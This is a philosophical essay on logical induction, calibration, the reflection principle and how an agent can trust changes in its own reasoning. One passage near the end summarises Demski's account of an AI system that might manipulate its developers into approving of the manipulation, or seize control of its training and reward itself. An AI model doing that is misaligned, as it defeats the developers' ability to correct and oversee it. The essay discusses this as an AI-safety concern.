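Similar arguments show that a logical inductor's credences are coherent in the limit. If its credence in a theorem settled at 0.9, a trader could wait for the proof to appear and then buy a ticket every day at a profit of about $0.10. If its credences in A and not-A added up to 0.9, a trader could profit by buying both tickets, without knowing what A means. But a logical inductor may be incoherent on any particular day, so it isn't guaranteed to meet the one requirement that Jeffrey kept, that an agent's credences be coherent at each time.

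A logical inductor can also become confident in statements before they are proved. Suppose a program takes a whole number and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program proves it for any single input, but this takes longer and longer for larger inputs. A logical inductor will eventually learn to give a credence close to 1 to "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, perhaps long before anyone could finish the calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results to begin trusting the rest.

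When it can't find such a pattern, it uses frequencies instead. If no efficient method predicts certain very late digits of π better than chance, its credence that a given one of those digits is a 7 will approach 0.1.

### Calibration without an outside view

The forecaster had to look outside her spreadsheet to notice that events she rated at 80% happened 90% of the time. In a logical inductor, one of the traders can make this correction. If 90% of the sentences priced at about $0.80 turn out to be true, a trader that buys tickets on such sentences makes an average of about $0.10 on each, even without an explanation of why the prices are too low. The trader can't go on making money this way, so the error must disappear.

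Suppose a program can efficiently generate a sequence of sentences, each of which the deductive process will eventually settle. Suppose also that, for infinitely many n, the inductor gives the nth sentence a credence of about 0.8 at step n. If the proportion of these sentences that are true approaches a limit, that limit is about 0.8.

The condition about a limit matters. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where every sentence in a group is true if a certain very late digit of π is even, and false if it is odd. An agent that can't predict these digits should give each sentence a credence of 0.5. But each time a group ends, it contains about 90% of the sentences so far, so the agent will look badly calibrated. Here the theorem guarantees only that the proportion of truths keeps returning to about one half.

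An agent can also fake calibration by giving a credence of 0.8 to some sentences it is sure of, to make up for others where 0.8 is too high. The paper therefore proves a stronger result, that no efficient method of selecting sentences will reveal a lasting bias in one direction, as long as either the frequencies converge or the inductor learns how earlier cases turned out before judging the next.

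### A weaker kind of self-trust

A logical inductor can have credences about its own future credences, because a program computes those future credences. Over time, it approximately satisfies the martingale property. For an efficiently generated sequence of sentences, its credence in the nth sentence on day n approaches the credence it expects to have on a chosen later day.

The reflection principle is harder to satisfy. Let L be the sentence "the inductor's credence in L tomorrow will be below 0.5". Logicians know how to construct such sentences. If tomorrow's credence is exactly 0.5, L is false, so today's credence in L conditional on that should be 0, but reflection requires it to be 0.5.

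Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by making the condition slightly vague. Roughly, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}[\,X \mid P_{\text{later}}(X) > p\,] \gtrsim p,$$

where a later credence only just above p counts partly as satisfying the condition, and one that exceeds p by a small margin counts fully. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall disappears in the limit. On the supposition that its credence in L will be extremely close to 0.5, the inductor's present credence in L is also about 0.5. It trusts its later judgment in general, but can still recognize that its later self will be wrong about a paradoxical sentence if its credence is known exactly.

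In the paper's example of such a sentence, a friend with a precise brain scanner asks how confident you are that your credence in this very claim will be below 0.8 at ten tomorrow morning. If you become sure that it will be, your credence rises above 0.8 and the claim is false, but if you become sure that it won't, your credence falls and the claim is true. A logical inductor's credences in claims of this kind approach 0.8, so closely that no trader can tell which side of 0.8 they will fall on. If traders could buy at every price below $0.80 and sell at every other price, no price would be stable, which is another reason for requiring their orders to vary continuously with price.

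### Does a logical inductor change its updating rule?

The algorithm that sets the prices never changes. Every day it adds another trader, limits how much each can lose, and searches for prices that balance their orders. The traders represent different ways of revising beliefs, and how much each one can influence the prices changes over time.

Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes differ by less than some fixed number. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that this tempted them to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. Suppose one trader treats partial results like Zhang's as strong evidence and, after the news, orders 0.6 − p tickets on the conjecture at price p. A second trader discounts such results and orders 0.2 − p. If the first trader's orders carry three times the weight of the second's,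 the orders balance at a price of $0.50. If the first trader has lost so much money on similar bets that the weights are reversed, they balance at $0.30.

The inductor would therefore respond differently to the same theorem depending on which traders had done well. Someone who saw only its credences might conclude that its standards of evidence had changed. Whether this is a change of rule depends on whether "rule" means the fixed algorithm or the shifting balance among the traders. The same ambiguity applied to the agent that moved from Laplace's rule to the alternation method, though conditionalization produced that shift.

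The two designs also differ in that a Bayesian mixture combines complete hypotheses, each with a probability for whatever might happen next, while an inductor combines traders, which may each trade on a single rule, such as that A and not-A should cost $1 together. Traders' orders can depend on the prices that result from everyone's orders, so traders can correct the combined opinion directly. This lets an inductor use a criticism before it has an alternative theory, which the catch-all hypothesis couldn't do for a Bayesian.

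An agent can still conditionalize on a new axiom and meet the logical induction criterion, because a logical inductor's credences conditional on a sentence form a logical inductor for the original deductive process with that sentence added. But the criterion doesn't require this, and the algorithm doesn't use conditionalization to update its prices from one day to the next. Superconditioning doesn't directly give a Bayesian description of these daily changes either, since that theorem compares two coherent sets of credences and the inductor's daily credences needn't be coherent.

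A defender of conditionalization can still hope that someone will find a better prior than Eisenstat's. Until then, they have to choose between an agent that conditionalizes but learns little from patterns in what it has proved, and one that learns these patterns some other way. The second seems the better model of rational thought for an agent with limited computing power.

### What the theorems leave open

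Nearly all of these guarantees concern the limit. An agent could have absurd credences for its first million days and still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits in a million days. We therefore can't use the criterion to judge whether a credence is reasonable today.

There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and return a day after which, if the sentence is a theorem, the inductor's credence in it stays within that margin of 1. We could then run two searches at once, one for a proof of the sentence and one for a margin and a later day on which the credence falls outside that margin. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the inductor's credence stays some distance below 1, so the second succeeds. Together the searches would decide whether any given sentence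 is provable, which no method can do.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff's mixture, as a theoretical model that practical methods might imitate. It doesn't select which questions to work on, and someone interested in one conjecture can't direct its computation towards it.

Two logical inductors may disagree forever. For example, the standard axioms of arithmetic can't prove their own consistency if they are consistent. An inductor that learns only from proofs based on these axioms will become confident that no contradiction appears in proofs up to any given length, but its credence that the axioms are consistent will settle strictly between 0 and 1, and another inductor's may settle at a different value. Demski holds that one inductor has no reason to defer to another on undecidable sentences, even if the other has thought for much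 longer. He thinks they will eventually trust each other on matters where both get enough feedback, though he relies on an unpublished theorem for this.

It is also disputed whether a logical inductor has beliefs about itself. One of Demski's readers argued that it has credences about the outputs of its own program, but doesn't know that it is that program. It learns to trust the program because the results are good, as it would with any other program. Demski agrees that this raises a philosophical problem, but thinks that research can proceed without solving it. He takes the self-trust theorems to be about the inductor as a mathematical object. They don't give it a reason to trust what its physical computer will output tomorrow, since a cosmic ray might corrupt the calculation overnight.

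## Which changes of method an agent can trust

A logical inductor has reason to trust changes in its beliefs that come from more computing, but not changes caused by a cosmic ray corrupting its memory. People who expect to think differently later have a similar problem, because the change could improve their reasoning or damage it.

Suppose two dogmatic probabilists each give credence 0.1 to the claim that a rational person may change her mind without conditionalizing. One reads Jeffrey for a month and ends up with credence 0.9 in the claim and the habits of a radical probabilist. The other takes a pill that leaves her with exactly the same credences and habits. Most people would trust the change produced by reading more than the one produced by the pill. The probability axioms don't distinguish the two, since both women were coherent before and after. If neither woman foresaw her change,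 no bookmaker could have planned bets around it.

### A drug and a song

The reflection principle tells an agent to treat her later self as an expert, and drugs supply the plainest counterexamples. Christensen's involves a soft drink laced with a psychedelic. Suppose you know that everyone who drinks it becomes 99% confident that they can fly. Reflection requires

$$P(\text{I can fly} \mid Q(\text{I can fly}) = 0.99) = 0.99,$$

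but the sensible value is close to zero. Ulysses has the same trouble without a drug. As van Fraassen reads the story, Ulysses believes that steering towards the rocks would be disastrous, and expects to believe, once he hears the sirens, that it would lead to peace and happiness.

Van Fraassen's General Reflection Principle is safer in some cases, because it only requires your present opinion to lie within the range of opinions you may come to have. If you think you are prone to overconfidence, you can satisfy it by expecting a wider range. But if you are certain you are about to finish the drink, the range contains only 0.99, and your present credence lies outside it.

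The general principle is also stronger than it looks. Van Fraassen applies it to expectations as well as credences, and recovers the original principle. Choose an event A and a number x. Define a quantity that is 0 if your later credence in A is anything other than x. If your later credence is x, the quantity is 1 − x when A is true and −x when A is false. Someone whose credence in A is x expects this quantity to be x(1 − x) − (1 − x)x, which is 0. So whatever credence you come to have in A, you will expect the quantity to be 0, and the general principle requires you to expect 0 now:

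$$(1-x)\,P(A \text{ and } Q(A)=x) - x\,P(\text{not-}A \text{ and } Q(A)=x) = 0.$$

Rearranging gives P(A | Q(A) = x) = x. The derivation assumes that the agent has exact credences and will know what they are. Such an agent gains nothing by using the general principle instead.

### Van Fraassen's defence

In *Belief and the Will* (1984), van Fraassen defended reflection with a Dutch book argument. Behind the argument was a view that Green and Hitchcock, in *Reflections on reflection* (1994), call voluntarism, on which stating a credence means making a commitment, much like a promise. They contrast it with descriptivism, on which such statements merely describe the speaker. Someone who promises to return a book but adds that she probably won't undercuts her promise. Someone who says that rain is 70% likely, but that by tomorrow she will have drifted to 20% for no good reason, similarly undercuts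 her opinion.

By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to base the principle on betting arguments, which he thought relied on an oversimplified theory of decision. He argued instead that any supposed counterexample faces a dilemma. His main example is a scientist whose team discovers that philosophical materialism results from a dietary deficiency. The scientist is not a materialist, but he has learned that he will have this deficiency for the next five years. The question is whether he should expect to become a materialist.

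Van Fraassen compares the question to asking the person who looks after a department's cookie fund what she would do if she began to feel strange urges to pocket the money. She would say that she'd resist them, and the scientist should likewise answer that, being forewarned, he will take care to change his mind only for good reasons. This needn't take great self-control. People who predict rain from the pain of their chilblains adjust when the condition gets worse by waiting for a sharper pain. Similarly, the scientist may come to feel more sympathy for materialism without counting that sympathy as his considered opinion.

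If the deficiency also destroys his ability to make this correction, he will be unable to control impulses that he now considers irrational. What he says then won't express his own opinions, any more than talking in his sleep would. Reflection covers only genuine opinions, so it no longer applies to him, just as it doesn't apply to the time after his death.

Forgetting doesn't fit either half of the dilemma well. The diner in Talbott's example is sure today that she had spaghetti last night, but expects that in a year her credence in this will be only 0.1. Van Fraassen, whose version of the case uses a croissant, recommends that a year later she have a definite opinion about how often she ate the dish but none about any particular day. A completely vague opinion rules nothing out, so it satisfies the general principle. But if she knows that she ate spaghetti on a tenth of all nights, she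 has a good reason for a credence of 0.1, and it seems unreasonable to make her give it up to save the principle.

The two probabilists raise a worse difficulty. The scientist uses his present standards to decide which of his later impulses are irrational. By a dogmatist's present standards, any change of credence other than conditionalization is irrational, so she must regard the habits she would acquire from Jeffrey's book as a disability, just like the effects of the pill. The defence may save the reflection principle, but it can't help someone whose idea of a good reason may itself change.

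### Restricting the principle to learning

Jeffrey preferred to amend the principle so that an agent defers only to later opinions she would reach by a transition she now considers reasonable. Van Fraassen thought this conceded too much, though he accepted that fear, fatigue, alcohol and infatuation fall somewhere between ordinary thinking and mental death. In practice they would agree about most cases. For example, both could dismiss a drunk's opinion about his driving, Jeffrey because it is unreasonable and van Fraassen because it isn't really the drunk's opinion.

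*In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger 2013) derives reflection principles from the aim of minimizing expected inaccuracy. Let c be an agent's present credence in X, given that her later credence in X will be y. On that condition, she expects y's Brier penalty to exceed c's by (y − c)², so she expects to do better by replacing y with c unless the two are equal. Reflection therefore holds when she sees no way of making her later credences more accurate once she knows what they are. In the soft drink example, y is 0.99 and c is nearly 0, so she expects the correction to reduce her penalty by about 0.98.

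His later chapter *Radical Probabilism* gives a similar rationale. An agent's credences before and after learning can both be her best estimates only if they cohere with each other. The reflection principle and the martingale property extend this idea to cases where no proposition expresses what she learned.

On this reading, the drug is not a counterexample to the principle. You violate reflection because you don't expect the drug to teach you anything about flying. That seems right, but it makes the principle a record of which changes an agent already trusts. Someone who mistook the drug for a truth serum would satisfy the principle despite being badly wrong.

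The agent also cannot tell which changes to trust by their causes alone. Noam Tiran argues from recent empirical work that just one or two psychedelic trips may make people either more or less virtuous in forming beliefs. If an agent had good evidence that a certain drug made people better calibrated, it could be sensible for her to defer to the opinions she would have after taking it.

### A process that the agent endorses

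Demski's account of trust replaces the later self with a way of thinking. He says that a radical probabilist has a notion of a "virtuous epistemic process" and is willing to believe its next output. Write P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on for the credences she would reach by thinking in a way she endorses. If she takes a psychedelic pill after the third stage, her credences might instead run

$$P_1,\ P_2,\ P_3,\ Q,\ R,\ S,\ \ldots$$

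At the third stage she trusts P₄, whatever it turns out to be. She has no reason to trust Q, though Q is what she would actually believe next.

A change of method can fail even when the new sequence of credences is coherent. Demski considers a second person whose credences run Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on, and who reasons as well as the first. Suppose that on day 3 the first person has credence 0.6 in rain at the weekend, and that another day's thought will move her to 0.5 or 0.7 with equal probability. The second person has credence 0.2 and will move to 0.1 or 0.3, also with equal probability. Each satisfies the martingale property. Now suppose the first person knows she will wake up on day 4 with the second person's credences, so that her own sequence becomes P₁, P₂, P₃, Q₄, Q₅. This sequence violates the martingale property. On day 3 a bookmaker can sell her a ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if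 it rains, then buy it back on day 4 for at most $0.30, so she is sure to lose at least $0.30.

The link between P₃ and Q₄ fails because the first person does not trust the second. If she did, her credence on day 3 would already match her expectation of Q₄, and she would lose nothing from the switch. As it is, she has no reason to want the switch, whether or not she foresees it.

When a reader asked Demski how this follows from the axioms, he admitted that it doesn't, but said he sees it as the sensible interpretation of them. The same reader wondered whether someone's notion of virtue could be so loose that she trusted whatever she came to believe next. In reply, Demski named nothing in the axioms that would prevent this. A second reader complained that the theory leaves the virtuous process as a free parameter. It permits an agent to distrust the pill, but doesn't explain why she should.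 Looking for Dutch books against her also requires knowing which of her later credences belong to the process. Logical induction identifies the process for one kind of agent, but Demski grants that people generally have no clean specification of their own thinking, and so can't always tell whether a change continues that thinking or disrupts it.

Whether the reader of Jeffrey continued her own process or left it therefore depends on what she endorsed before reading him. If she endorsed thinking arguments through and trusting the result, as nearly everybody does in practice, her new credences continue that process. If she was a dogmatist who endorsed only conditionalization, she has left her process, just as the pill-taker did.

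### Deferring to a better-informed rule

Demski gives the same form to trust in another person as to trust in oneself. If R is the source, an agent who defers to it about X satisfies

$$P(X \mid R(X) = y) = y.$$

R can be a friend who has seen the weather charts or a computation that nobody has run yet. It can also be an updating rule. The agent then needs the condition to hold for each piece of evidence E that she might feed into the rule. With R_E(X) for the credence that the rule would give to X after E, it becomes

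$$P(X \mid E \text{ and } R_E(X) = y) = y.$$

Suppose she can work out what credence the rule would give X after E. Then learning that R_E(X) = y gives her no new information, and the condition reduces to P(X | E) = y. So if she can predict a rule's output, she can defer to the rule only if that output is what conditionalization would give her. Peter could calculate that the preacher's rule would give a fifth ace 0.9, while his own conditional credence was 0.87, so he couldn't defer to it. The program with the hundred-digit number could defer to its test because it couldn't predict the test's result.

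A permanent switch requires more than this. An apprentice may rightly trust her teacher's judgment over her own today, and still expect to overtake him in ten years. She should ask for his opinion and go on developing hers. To replace her method for good, she has to expect the new one to be better at each later date than hers would have become by then. (Demski also describes an extreme case, in which she would defer to the source no matter how long she had thought about the question herself.)

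The formula distinguishes the pill from the book. The pill would raise the pill-taker's credence to 0.9 whether or not the claim about rationality was true. Learning that it will do so is no evidence for the claim, so her conditional credence stays at 0.1.

The book won't necessarily leave the reader better off. Moving from 0.1 to 0.9 changes her odds from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. Before she opens the book, she can defer completely to the opinion it will give her only if she thinks it is 81 times as likely to bring her to 0.9 if the claim is true as if it is false. (Like the program's credence about its number, these are the credences of someone who hasn't worked everything out.) Clever books have persuaded many people of falsehoods, so a modest reader might put the ratio at 5. If she then learned only that the book would take her to 0.9, she should move to about 0.36.

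An agent who reads the book sees its arguments, which give her more information than the fact that they convinced her. But as she reads, the book changes the judgment she uses to assess them. In this respect the book and the pill differ in degree, and a sufficiently manipulative book would be no better than a pill.

### A highest rule

To apply the formula, the agent must judge how reliable the new rule is, using her present method. If she doubts that method too, she needs a standard for judging it, and she may come to doubt that standard. This could lead to a regress, because every change of rule seems to depend on a method or standard that might itself have to change.

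An agent could stop the regress of rules for revising rules by having one rule that she never revises. She could change her other habits of reasoning, but only when this highest rule requires it. Elga and Field each gave reasons for thinking that a basic rule must be exempt from criticism by its own standards. The highest rule would still have to specify what she should do when she seems to be reasoning badly, so it would have to cover cases in which the rule itself fails.

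Maria Lasonen-Aarnio (2014) argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* that rules of this kind run into problems. The paper concerns evidence that a belief came from a flawed process, such as reasoning distorted by a drug. For example, a student might correctly prove a theorem and then hear that somebody put such a drug in her coffee. Two attractive rules would then conflict, since one requires her to believe what she has proved and the other requires her to suspend judgment when she has good evidence that her reasoning has gone wrong.

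Both rules might be parts of one complete rule that specifies what to believe in every possible situation, which Lasonen-Aarnio calls an Über-rule. Even then, the student could get evidence that she is misapplying the complete rule, for example because the drug might affect her ability to weigh evidence about drugs. If the rule already covers this case, she should follow it despite strong evidence that she is misapplying it, which is what the second rule was meant to prevent. If it doesn't, it needs another clause, and she could get evidence that she is misapplying that clause too.

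Lasonen-Aarnio also finds problems with ranking the rules by authority, and with accepting that some situations make it impossible to follow them all. She concludes that a belief can be rational even when the person has what looks like strong evidence that it isn't. This ends the regress in one sense, since an agent only has to follow the right rule, whether or not she can tell that she is following it. But it is little help to an agent wondering whether to switch rules, because she wants to know which rule is right.

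Suppose conditionalization is nevertheless the highest rule. The reader has learned that Jeffrey gave certain arguments and that she could find no hole in them. If her prior made these discoveries 81 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, conditionalizing raises her credence from 0.1 to 0.9. The pill-taker has learned only that she swallowed a pill. Conditionalizing leaves her at 0.1, so her new credence is a mistake. This answer separates the two credences more cleanly than any other. But it doesn't justify the reader's new habits, because both women have stopped conditionalizing and the highest rule forbids that equally for both.

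### Changing standards by choice

Van Fraassen denies that anyone needs a highest rule. In *The Empirical Stance* (2002), he argues that a philosophical position such as empiricism may be a stance, made up of attitudes, commitments and ways of inquiring, rather than a belief about what the world is like. Coherence limits the stances a person may take but leaves a wide choice. He was partly interested in scientific revolutions, after which people accept ideas that were absurd by their old standards. An argument that met those standards couldn't have persuaded them. To explain how people make such a change, he draws on Jean-Paul Sartre's theory of the emotions, which treats an emotion as a way of transforming how one sees one's situation.

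This frees the dogmatist to adopt Jeffrey's habits without pretending that her old rule approved of them. Van Fraassen can also explain what went wrong with the pill. On his account, behaviour reveals a person's opinions only when it comes from "free, intentional mental activity", and the pill-taker, unlike the reader, didn't decide what to think.

Suppose, though, that the pill-taker had wanted to become a radical probabilist and took the pill to save herself a month of reading. Her decision was free, even if its effect on her wasn't. Van Fraassen could plausibly reply that freely taking a pill doesn't make the resulting opinions free. But a month of one-sided reading, undertaken to be convinced, is hard to distinguish from taking the pill, and every stage of the reading is intentional mental activity.

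Voluntarism also permits too much. A third dogmatist who freely adopts the fortune-teller's crystal ball and arranges her credences coherently around it has broken no rule. The reader has defended her own stance as a permissible choice, so she is in a poor position to call the dogmatist's stance irrational. She can dislike it or point out that crystal balls have a bad record, but the dogmatist can judge that record by what the crystal ball shows, and by that standard it is very good.

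### One step at a time

On a third view, the agent can change her method gradually, without a permanent standard or a leap. She uses her present method to decide whether to trust the next small change, then uses the slightly altered method to judge the one after. Every part of her method can eventually change, provided that she approves each change using the method she has at the time.

One might fear that a series of small, approved steps could end somewhere that the original agent would have rejected. If her trust at each stage is complete, she can't expect this to happen. Suppose that on day 1, conditional on having the credences q on day 2, her credences are exactly q, and that this holds for every q she considers possible. Suppose also that each such q satisfies the reflection principle with respect to day 3. Then

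$$\begin{aligned} P_1(X \text{ and } P_3(X)=y) &= \sum_q P_1(P_2=q)\,q(X \text{ and } P_3(X)=y) \\ &= \sum_q P_1(P_2=q)\;y\;q(P_3(X)=y) \\ &= y\,P_1(P_3(X)=y). \end{aligned}$$

Dividing by P₁(P₃(X) = y) shows that on day 1 she already defers to her credences on day 3. The argument extends to any number of days.

An agent seldom trusts a change of method completely. If she thinks each change has a 95% chance of being an improvement, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that twenty in a row are improvements is only about 36%. One bad change may also damage the judgment she uses to approve the next.

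The reader could have changed her method in this way, starting by conditionalizing on a good deal of evidence that people who rethink their conditional credences in mathematics do better than people who don't. That could have led her to let her own thinking move her credences in mathematics and, once that had gone well, in other subjects. At each stage she could have explained the change in terms she would have accepted a week earlier. A strict dogmatist would have had to choose her first departure from conditionalization as an action, based on its expected accuracy, because her updating rule couldn't produce it. The pill-taker made the whole change at once, with no earlier stage that supported it. If she had first studied trials in which the pill improved people's calibration, her old method might have supported taking it, which seems like the right result.

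The weakness of this view is that bad methods can also meet each other's standards. Members of a sect may approve each further step into its teachings by the standards they learned in the step before.

### Legitimate deliberation

In *Legitimate Deliberation* (November 2025), Demski distinguishes endorsement from legitimacy, which helps with the case of the sect. Alice endorses Bob's opinion when she satisfies the deference formula with respect to him. Legitimacy is the ideal that endorsement aims at. Endorsing a process doesn't make it legitimate, because people have endorsed bad reasoning before and may be doing so now. The members of the sect endorse each of their steps, but they can still be wrong to do so.

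Demski no longer treats reflection as a realistic standard for people. He wouldn't defer to his future self a year from now about what he ate for lunch yesterday, or to himself when he is dreaming, exhausted or drunk. He compares this to the law, under which a contract signed while drunk may be unenforceable.

Demski lists several dozen features that make reasoning more trustworthy, instead of giving a definition. For example, an argument is more trustworthy if it is valid, rests on few assumptions, and survives attempts to refute it. It also helps if nobody steered the argument towards a particular conclusion and no equally good argument supports the opposite. Demski suspects that no simple theory covers all these features. Even Solomonoff's mixture leaves open which computer language to write the programs in, and that choice affects the weight of every hypothesis.

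The essay is about how to build an AI system that people could trust, and its main example is similar to the drug case. Imagine a system that fully endorses its future beliefs, however it comes by them, while its developers continue to train it. If it expects them to decide tomorrow that it should have shut down today, it will shut down today. But it might also be able to manipulate the developers into approving of the manipulation, or to seize control of the training and reward itself for doing so, and it would trust the resulting beliefs. Demski proposes training the system to trust its later beliefs selectively, according to how legitimately it would have acquired them. This resembles Jeffrey's restriction to reasonable transitions, except that the agent now estimates what is reasonable, and can get this wrong and improve.

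The regress comes back here, because the system has to use a possibly mistaken sense of legitimacy to improve that same sense. Demski hopes that a system whose sense of legitimacy started nearly right would correct itself, which depends on whether errors shrink with revision. If each revision removed a tenth of the remaining error, twenty revisions would leave about 12% of it, but if each added a tenth, the error would grow nearly sevenfold. He describes the argument that would be needed but doesn't claim to have it, and he warns that a system that had learned to avoid most but not all kinds of manipulation could still be catastrophic. In the comments, one reader doubts that there is a single target to converge on, because people have conflicting ideas of legitimacy. Each idea might develop, through steps that are legitimate by its own standards, into something illegitimate by the standards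 of the others.

Of the two probabilists, the reader does better by this list. She can show Jeffrey's arguments to other people, who can check them for mistakes, whereas the pill-taker's credence of 0.9 came with no argument. If the pill-taker now read Jeffrey and agreed with every page, that would count for very little, because the pill would probably have made her agree with bad arguments for the same conclusion. She would do better to give the book, along with the best replies to it, to competent people who haven't taken the pill and ask what they think. The reader has reason to do the same, since a month alone with a persuasive author may have affected her judgment too.
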